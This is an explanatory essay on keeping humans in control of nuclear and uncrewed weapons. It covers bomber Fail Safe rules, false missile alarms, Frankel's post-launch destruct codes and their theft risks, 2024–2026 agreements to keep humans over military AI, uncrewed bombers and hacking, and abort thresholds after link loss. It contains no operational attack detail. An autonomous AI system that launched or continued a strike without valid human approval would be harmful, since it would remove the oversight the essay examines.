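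The same pressure could return during a war. Blair and colleagues argue that a president who ordered a small nuclear strike and feared losing contact afterwards might release a universal unlock code so that commanders could use other weapons later. Crews could then launch without further approval until someone changed the codes. Changing them takes about a day at a missile base and may take weeks for a submarine at sea.

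### Bombers that turned back unless told to go on

In the 1950s the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. It wanted to get them into the air at the first warning, even if it might be false. The Air Force described its solution, "Fail Safe", in a top-secret 1958 memo to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department has since published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews flew towards their targets as far as a set point, then turned back unless they had received the "go" word.

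The Air Force had tested whether it could reach crews in the air, and 95% of the aircraft received the word. The table uses that figure for an imaginary force of 20 bombers, and compares Fail Safe with the opposite rule, under which bombers attack unless someone recalls them:

| Rule | After a false alarm | After a real order to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Go on unless recalled | On average, one bomber attacks by mistake | All 20 attack |
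| Return unless ordered on | No bomber attacks | On average, one bomber turns back |

Bad radio reception can make one bomber in a group of 20 miss its orders. If bombers attack unless recalled, that bomber could start a nuclear war by mistake. Under Fail Safe, bombers turn back unless ordered to attack, so it would turn back, and the remaining 19 would be almost as strong a threat as 20. Fail Safe works like a lost-link plan in which an aircraft always turns back if it receives no signal.

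By late May 1958 officials had renamed the arrangement "positive control". (Hayes uses the phrase for the "always" half of the problem, which is nearly the opposite.) Eisenhower had asked whether bombers that reached their turning points without an order could wait there. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, only a small percentage could circle unless the wind was very favourable, because war plans already used nearly all of the bombers' range. Most had to turn back promptly, even if the order might come ten minutes later.

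*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes the bombers as orbiting near the Soviet Union until they received orders. The record of the meeting suggests that few bombers could have done this under the 1958 plans. How long an aircraft can wait depends on fuel as well as communications, so an aircraft with a perfect link may still have to decide early.

Positive control depended on well-trained crews. According to Time's 1958 article *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews always headed for the turning point without knowing whether the mission was a test. They therefore practised turning back many times under realistic conditions, which is unusual for an abort procedure. Airline pilots, for example, almost never reject a take-off close to V1 outside a simulator.

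The arrangement prevented an attack if no order arrived, but it did not protect against a false order to go on, so crews relied on authentication to tell genuine orders from false ones. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), an equipment fault sends American bombers to Moscow. The Air Force responded to such stories with a film about how hard it would be to start an unauthorised attack. According to the National Security Archive, which later put the film online, the Air Force never used it publicly.

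### Missiles and false alarms

In its 1958 note, the Air Force pointed out that missiles "could not be turned back", so launching them on a doubtful warning would be wrong. Two years later, planners for the National Security Council thought it "questionable" whether the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. They preferred to wait for proof that nuclear weapons had exploded.

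Waiting to launch is also dangerous, because land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, and a first strike could destroy many of them. By 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrived. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, defends keeping this option because it means an attacker can't count on the missiles still being in their silos. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting an attack, confirming it and reaching the president takes up much of that time.

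One night during Jimmy Carter's presidency, an officer telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Just before Brzezinski called the president, other warning systems showed that there was no attack. The false alarm happened because someone had put a training tape into a warning computer.

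In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported a handful of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, write that Petrov "literally saved the world". That is probably too strong, because his superiors would have decided whether to retaliate and might also have doubted the report. But Petrov did check the computer's answer against something he knew independently of it, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have time to do.

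### Frankel's proposal

When the military tests a long-range missile, a range safety officer can destroy it in flight. The missiles that carry nuclear warheads in service have no such system. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that they should. Post-launch control would work in five steps:

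1. Radars, satellites or sensors near the silos detect the launch. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites, so each would carry a small transmitter to report its own launch.
2. The sensors pass the news to a control centre.
3. Someone decides whether to destroy the missile. Only people with the authority to order a launch may decide this.
4. The centre sends a destruct code, normally through satellites.
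5. The launching country informs other states, above all the target, and gives them the missile's position and path.

Frankel calculated that a satellite in geostationary orbit could reach the warheads with a 12-watt transmitter, which uses roughly as much power as an LED light bulb. Most of the cost would come from the satellites and from adding receivers to the warheads' casings.

Time is a more serious limit. Suppose that detection takes one minute and that the centre reserves ten minutes for sending and repeating the code, as Frankel's calculation does. In the last minute or so, hot gas around the warhead blocks most radio signals. For a 30-minute flight, that leaves:

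30 − (1 + 10 + 1) = 18 minutes to decide

A submarine's missile may take half as long to arrive as a land-based one, leaving only three minutes. The military could send the code more quickly, but would have less time to correct a failed transmission.

The fifth step may be the hardest, because the target country will see the missile on its radar and may retaliate before the destruct signal arrives. Even after the signal arrives, the target country needs proof that it worked. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but other countries could not see that it had succeeded. A conventional explosion might be faked and the warhead left intact. Frankel therefore considered setting off a very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth, since other countries' satellites could detect its X-rays. Physicists would find this convincing, but a frightened government might still take the explosion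 for the start of an attack. The explosion could also damage satellites.

Frankel found a basis for the plan in the 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. If one side's weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, that side must immediately make "every effort" to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon without causing damage. A country can do very little after a launch if its missiles have no receivers. But the agreement doesn't mention destruct systems, and both governments knew their missiles' capabilities when they signed it, so they probably didn't mean to promise new equipment.

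Costlow disputes the claim that the United States has no system for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorised launch, citing inhibit commands, manual locks and safety pins. These are real safeguards, and the Air Force pays teams to look for ways around them. But they all act before the missile leaves, so they don't undermine Frankel's case for a safeguard that works after launch.

### Could an enemy use the destruct code?

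The US Strategic Air Command, which used to control the bombers and land-based missiles, rejected destruct systems because the Soviet Union might find a way to trigger them all. Doing so would disarm part of the American force, so the Soviet Union might be tempted to strike first. In terms of the always/never dilemma, a device meant to help ensure that weapons are never used by accident or without authorization could prevent them from always working when ordered.

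Frankel's first reply concerns guessing. The destruct code would be a random number stored in the missile and at the control centre. A code of 32 binary digits has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A computer could run through them all in seconds, but the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. If it allowed 100:

100 ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.000000023

The enemy would succeed about two times in 100 million. Each missile could have its own code, so one lucky guess would stop only one missile. A longer code would make a correct guess even less likely. The missile's receiver could operate only at certain times or on certain frequencies, which an enemy would also have to discover.

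This calculation applies only to an enemy who knows nothing about the code. Someone who has stolen it needs only one attempt, however long it is. If there is a 1% chance that a spy has copied the code, theft is about 430,000 times as likely as a correct guess. A 1% chance is plausible, since John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold cipher material to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985.

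Frankel proposed several defences against theft. The military could change the codes regularly, store different missiles' codes in different places, and split each code between two centres so that a spy would need both parts. If the chance of theft were 1% at each centre, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of losing both parts would be one in 10,000. But a spy at the company that designed the system might get both at once. Splitting the codes also makes a necessary abort less reliable, because either centre might be out of action when someone needs its half. Frankel suggested requiring only some of the parts, such as any two out of three, which reduces that problem but gives a thief more places to try.

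The last defence is a second code that permanently switches off the missile's destruct receiver. After deciding irrevocably to attack, a president could send this "disable code" to make stolen destruct codes useless. This works well for a deliberate nuclear attack but poorly for a launch on warning, because the president would want to keep the power to abort until it was clear that the warning was real. Stolen destruct codes would therefore still work when post-launch control matters most. A rogue officer who obtained the disable code could also launch a missile that nobody could abort, so Frankel wanted to keep the code high in the chain of command.

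Bundy told Frankel that a president would want to hear "that there is no risk". No design can eliminate all risk, but the United States could limit the damage from stolen destruct codes by fitting destruct receivers only to its land-based missiles, which are the ones it might launch on warning. About half of its active warheads are on submarines, so an enemy who stole every code would still face devastating retaliation.

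Another objection is that leaders might launch more readily if they believed they could change their minds. Suppose that a president without post-launch control would launch on one serious false alarm in 100. A destruct system that worked nine times out of ten would reduce the chance of disaster to one in 1,000 if presidents behaved as before. If it led them to launch on one false alarm in five, the chance would rise to one in 50. Frankel acknowledged that a leader might "play chicken" in this way but thought Cold War history made it unlikely. However, Cold War leaders knew they could not call a missile back, so their behavior is weak evidence of how leaders with a destruct system would act.

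### A revival in 2024

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, argued in 2024 that fears of sabotage were out of date. They proposed a secure one-way radio link, so that the missile could receive an abort command but send nothing that might help an enemy. The military could load the codes just before launch. Depending on where the missile was, the command could destroy the rocket during the climb, send it into outer space, or disarm the warhead later.

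Allen and Levin wanted the Pentagon to include this in Sentinel, the programme to replace its roughly 400 land-based missiles. Adding receivers to a new missile should be easier than refitting an old one. Encryption and chip security have improved greatly since 1990, so Allen and Levin are right that the risk of someone breaking the signal is smaller than the Strategic Air Command believed.

Loading codes at the last moment would also give a spy less time to steal them. But in an unauthorised launch, the people launching the missile might also load the code, and they could load a wrong one. Allen and Levin also say less than Frankel about how to convince the target country that the weapon is harmless. Better encryption doesn't solve either problem. No American missile has post-launch control, but the case for it seems stronger than that would suggest, at least for a president who discovers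 within ten minutes that the warning was false.

### Promises to keep people in control

Governments have agreed more readily on who should start a nuclear attack than on how to stop one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked their agreement to a provision in the American defence act that Congress passed the following month.

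Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also covers the checks crews use to confirm that an order is genuine, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The provision is law, but AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* titles it a "Sense of Congress", a form legislators use to state a view rather than create an offence. The Senate's 2027 defence bill also addresses the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, but the bill does not appear to have become law.

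In September 2026 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, asked President Trump to obtain a similar commitment from Xi. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, and met again in Shenzhen in November.

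Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent didn't define a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Compliance would also be hard to check, since an inspector would have to know what the other side's software does and what its officers do with the results.

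Russia was not part of the Lima statement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may agree more easily about AI in nuclear forces than about other nuclear questions.

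A president could keep all of these promises and still launch missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, since a person would have made the decision. To reduce this danger, an agreement would have to cover warning as well as launch. For example, each country could promise not to treat an AI system's report of an attack as confirmed until a different kind of sensor, which does not feed the same software, had also detected it.

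## Bombers without crews, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

The B-21 Raider, the newest American bomber, is a stealth aircraft designed to carry nuclear and conventional weapons. The Pentagon wanted it to be able to fly without a crew aboard who could turn it back, but the Air Force has decided to fly it with two pilots.

### The B-21's crew

The Defense Secretary directed the Air Force to develop a bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations". That wording became public in 2017, when TWZ obtained a redacted 2015 audit and published *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable*. According to the audit, the B-21 would be able to drop a nuclear bomb two years after it first became operational (BloombergQuint, *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog*, 2017). The published parts of the audit don't show whether it would ever carry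 that bomb without a crew.

On August 15, 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, proposed crewing the B-21 with one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in sensors and weapons. Trimble notes in *Weapon Specialist Could Replace One Pilot In B-21 Cockpit* that American strategic bombers have historically flown with two fully trained pilots. But the B-21's cockpit has only two seats, and Bussiere thought the work went far beyond flying and included managing sensors, operating against enemy radars and radios, and replanning during combat. The weapon systems officer would probably have learned to land the aircraft in case the pilot collapsed. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* took the proposal as a strong sign that the B-21 was already highly automated.

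D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* that the Air Force rejected the idea on July 9, 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* attributes the decision to a "careful analysis of the B-21's advanced capabilities", which showed that two pilots best suited the aircraft's missions. Some weapon systems officers will train as pilots to retain their combat experience for the B-21. The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons or any doubt about automation.

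Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, had said slightly more in January. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, quotes him recalling the same debate over the B-2, which got two pilots partly because each aircraft cost so much and the Air Force was buying so few. Scarcity is a weaker reason for putting two pilots in the B-21, since the Air Force plans to buy at least 100, about five times the size of its B-2 fleet. Two pilots can also take turns sleeping on a long mission, which European regulators do not allow on airliners.

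The Air Force could still fly the B-21 without a crew one day. It would then not need to plan crew rescues in defended airspace, and it could move bombers between bases without tying up crews. But it would be sending some of its most secret technology over enemy territory with nobody aboard to handle unexpected problems.

### Officers, pilots and a think tank

General Robin Rand, who led Global Strike Command in 2016, planned to keep people in the cockpit. He offered a preference more than an argument in *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016), saying "I like the man in the loop" and adding that this applied particularly to nuclear missions.

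Lieutenant General James Kowalski, an earlier head of the command, had seen no good case that an uncrewed bomber would be better at long-range strikes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wondered whether software could reliably bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft home from a chaotic environment, a question that tests could answer. Software has improved greatly since then, but public trials of uncrewed jets have not come close to a flight deep into defended airspace.

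Several B-2 pilots argued for keeping crews on bombers at an event in Washington marking 15 years since they bombed Afghanistan in 2001. According to Breaking Defense, they wanted people aboard for "Sully moments", named after the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River. Nobody knows how many bombers crews would save in such moments, or how many airliners pilots save. A long mission far from any friendly airfield gives a crew more chances to be useful, but it also exhausts them, and one pilot compared the flight to spending two days in a small closet.

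General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, disagreed with his Air Force colleagues. According to a commentary archived by the Cato Institute, he said that nobody had shown him anything that required a person in the bomber. He also pointed out that ballistic missiles carry nuclear weapons with nobody aboard.

*America's New Stealth Jets Don't Need Pilots* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, goes further, arguing that crewed bombers had lost their relevance before the B-21 programme began. It says that missiles and uncrewed aircraft can already hit distant targets for much less money. One of its examples is a cruise missile with a range of 500 miles that costs $1.5 million. The Air Force quoted a price of $550 million for a B-21 in 2016, enough to buy about 370 of these missiles.

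A bomber can fly many missions, though, and a 500-mile missile needs something to carry it most of the way to a target deep inside China. The Stimson Center's argument is stronger for conventional strikes than for nuclear ones. A government that replaced its nuclear bombers with ballistic missiles could still hit the targets, but it would lose the only part of its force it can call back.

### Nuclear weapons on patrol

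Horowitz and colleagues in effect reply to Cartwright. A missile stays under guard in its silo until people decide to launch it, but an uncrewed bomber could carry a nuclear weapon on patrol before anyone had decided to use it. Whether the bomber attacked would then depend on its data link and software.

An uncrewed bomber's main attraction is endurance. An enemy can destroy bombers on the ground in a surprise attack, so a government that keeps some in the air has less reason to fear such an attack or to launch early. Horowitz and colleagues give 40 hours as the longest B-2 mission, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours without refuelling. The B-2 that flew longest over Afghanistan was in use for about 70 hours, but a fresh crew took over on Diego Garcia for the flight home. The record for an aircraft refuelled in flight is 64 days, set in 1958 by two men who took turns flying a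 small Cessna, but a bomber crew would not be asked to do the same.

Patrols are dangerous even with a crew. The United States kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air during the 1960s and stopped after two crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material. Longer flights would mean fewer take-offs and landings. Keeping ten aircraft up for 30 days takes 180 flights of 40 hours, or 90 flights of 80 hours. But the total hours in the air would be the same, so the risk of an engine failure or a collision on patrol would remain.

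Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that a poorer nuclear state might see uncrewed aircraft as a cheap, long-range alternative to bombers, but they point out that cheap aircraft would be less likely to survive enemy defences.

They weigh these benefits against several ways of losing control. Designers can program an aircraft to go home if its link fails, but this does not always work, and it failed on the US Navy helicopter that flew towards Washington in 2010. When the RQ-170 drone came down in Iran in 2011, Iran gained a stealth aircraft to study. If the drone had been nuclear-armed, Iran would have gained a bomb as well. In Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, an unnamed senior defence official says that aircraft with pilots, by contrast, land where the pilots want them to.

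An enemy might also hack the aircraft, either through its link or by planting malicious software in the equipment that mechanics use to maintain it. A crew could switch off a compromised system by hand. Removing the link would prevent hacking through it, but commanders could then no longer recall the aircraft. In the worst case, a third country could take control of the aircraft and start a war between two others. Horowitz and colleagues consider this less likely, and it would be very difficult to do, but an ordinary fault could also send the aircraft the wrong way without any hacking.

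They expect the United States to avoid uncrewed nuclear bombers, but they expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be more willing to take the risk. CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) cites the commander of Russia's long-range aircraft, who said in 2012 that Russia was considering a pilotless nuclear bomber. Russia has gone further under water, with a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo called Poseidon or Status-6. At its reported top speed, the torpedo would take about 41 hours to travel from the strait between Greenland and Iceland to New York. If Russia could not recall it, the torpedo could still strike after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

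### Threats that nobody can withdraw

A government might remove human control to make its threats more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether this would work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In later versions, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In some of these, he would make the final decision, and in others, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

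In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised people's estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with Putin's own threat. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was 20% when it was automated and 11% when it was Putin's own. People also thought an accidental launch was more likely with the automated threat. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

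The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, produced almost the opposite pattern. The MPs gave nearly the same estimate of the chance of nuclear use whether Putin (38.5%) or a computer (39.1%) would decide, but they were about nine percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down.

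The evidence that automation makes threats work better is therefore mixed, and the experiments probably overstated the effect, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove what its software would do. Schwartz and Horowitz tested an automatic launch system, not an aircraft, and they do not recommend building such a system. But the incentive they describe could also apply to bombers, because the ability to recall a bomber makes it both safer and less frightening.

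### Five points of comparison

Nuclear forces rely on approval before launch and cannot control their missiles afterward. With an uncrewed conventional aircraft, an operator can approve a strike and still call it off while the link works. But approval is a weaker safeguard without a crew. A forged order to a crewed bomber has to deceive the people who arm and release the weapon, whereas one sent to an uncrewed bomber could trigger both steps directly, so much more depends on encryption.

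Under positive control, a bomber crew that received no order to attack went home. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system, Perimeter, in which silence from the leadership could instead lead to a launch. Accounts differ, and some former officials said it never entered service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military leadership, it would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. This was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait out a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died.

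The right response to losing contact with command depends on the likely cause. In peacetime, the cause is probably a broken radio. After a nuclear attack, the leaders may be dead. Near a defended target, the enemy is probably jamming the signal, which is not evidence that the commander has changed the order.

A president may have only a few minutes to respond to a missile warning, while a bomber takes hours to reach its target. A conventional strike aircraft may be minutes from its target when its link fails, but its commander can usually wait, because missing one target seldom loses a war. A slow weapon gives people more time to decide only if they can still communicate with it, which is hard with the Poseidon torpedo because radio signals travel badly under water.

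A nuclear bomber should have a far lower threshold for aborting than a conventional aircraft. If it turns back by mistake, the rest of the force still deters an enemy, but if it fails to abort when it should, it could start a nuclear war. In a conventional attack, the whole mission may fail if one aircraft turns back.

A single software fault or stolen code could take a whole fleet out of action at once. In 2007 a software fault disabled the navigation, fuel systems and some communications of eight F-22s as they crossed the international date line on their way to Japan. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii by sight. An uncrewed aircraft with the same fault could have done this only if its designers had prepared it to. Stolen codes pose a similar danger, as Strategic Air Command argued about destruct receivers on missiles. An enemy who stole the recall code for a fleet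 of CCAs could send them home. The Air Force might lose a battle as a result, but it could change the code and use the same aircraft the next day.

### A strike aircraft loses its link

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is on its way to bomb a missile launcher parked in a town, and loses its link 12 minutes before the bomb would land. If no person has ordered the attack yet, the aircraft should hold fire and return to base, because it has no approval to act on. The decision is harder if an operator has already ordered it to hit this launcher.

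The approval gets less reliable as it gets older. Suppose the chance of a wrongful strike was 2% when the link failed and rises by half a percentage point each minute, because the launcher may leave or people may gather around it. When the bomb lands 12 minutes after the failure, the chance is 8%. If destroying the launcher is worth 10 units and a wrongful strike does 90 units of harm, the abort threshold is 10%, as it was for the fighter running short of fuel, so the aircraft should continue. The risk reaches 10% after 16 minutes, so the approval should expire then. If the aircraft circled for five minutes to try to regain the link, its bomb would land after 17 minutes, when the approval had already expired.

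The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Loss from turning back | Abort threshold | Approval lasts | With 12 minutes to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, only one chance to hit it | 10 | 10% | 16 minutes | Continue |
| Launcher, 80% chance of hitting it tomorrow | 2 | 2.2% | About 20 seconds | Turn back |
| Launcher firing at friendly troops | 30 | 25% | 46 minutes | Continue |
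| Bridge, where the risk rises by only 0.1 points a minute | 10 | 10% | 80 minutes | Continue |
| Launcher, but the aircraft carries a nuclear bomb | 10 | About one in a million | Not at all | Turn back |

The last row assumes that a wrongful nuclear strike does 10 million units of harm. With that much harm at stake, even the 2% doubt that existed before the link failed is far too high.

Jamming can change the result. If a jammer cut the link and will still be there tomorrow, the chance of hitting the launcher on a second attempt might fall from 80% to 20%. The loss from turning back then rises from 2 to 8 and the threshold to about 8.2%, so the aircraft should continue, but only by a narrow margin. However, a jammer reveals its position by transmitting, so the air force may be able to destroy it first. It could then let its aircraft turn back without giving up the target.

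American policy requires an attack to stop if it cannot stay within its intended limits, so an air force could make the expiry time one of those limits. The operator would set it before the flight, allowing longer for a bridge than for a launcher in a town. The software would then only have to check whether impact would come before the expiry time, instead of judging how much the town might have changed.

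### Which nuclear practices transfer

Under the main rule of positive control, a bomber attacks only on an order it can authenticate, and otherwise returns to base. This rule transfers well to uncrewed aircraft, as does the crews' habit of practising the turn back. An air force could cut the link to the aircraft on training flights without warning the operators, and check that every aircraft follows its plan.

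The nuclear rule of turning back whenever no signal arrives does not work for conventional bombers, because an enemy could defend each target with a cheap jammer. A nuclear force can accept the rule because it has other weapons and because continuing without a signal would be so much worse than turning back.

The nuclear two-person rule also suits slow tasks, such as installing new mission software or setting the area where an aircraft may attack. Requiring two people to approve every shot would often take too long, so a conventional strike should need at least one person to start it. Stopping it should require no more than one, because a delay could kill people.

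Strategic Air Command's objection to destruct codes is also much weaker for conventional weapons. An enemy who stole a code could stop a day's attacks, but that would not tempt it to start a nuclear war. An air force can therefore fit its bombs and missiles with a way to call them off after release, if they fly long enough for it to be useful.

Conventional practice should not apply to nuclear bombers either. Letting an approval to strike remain valid after the communications link is lost is reasonable for a conventional bomb aimed at a bridge, but on an uncrewed nuclear bomber it would mean that nobody could prevent a nuclear attack for several minutes.
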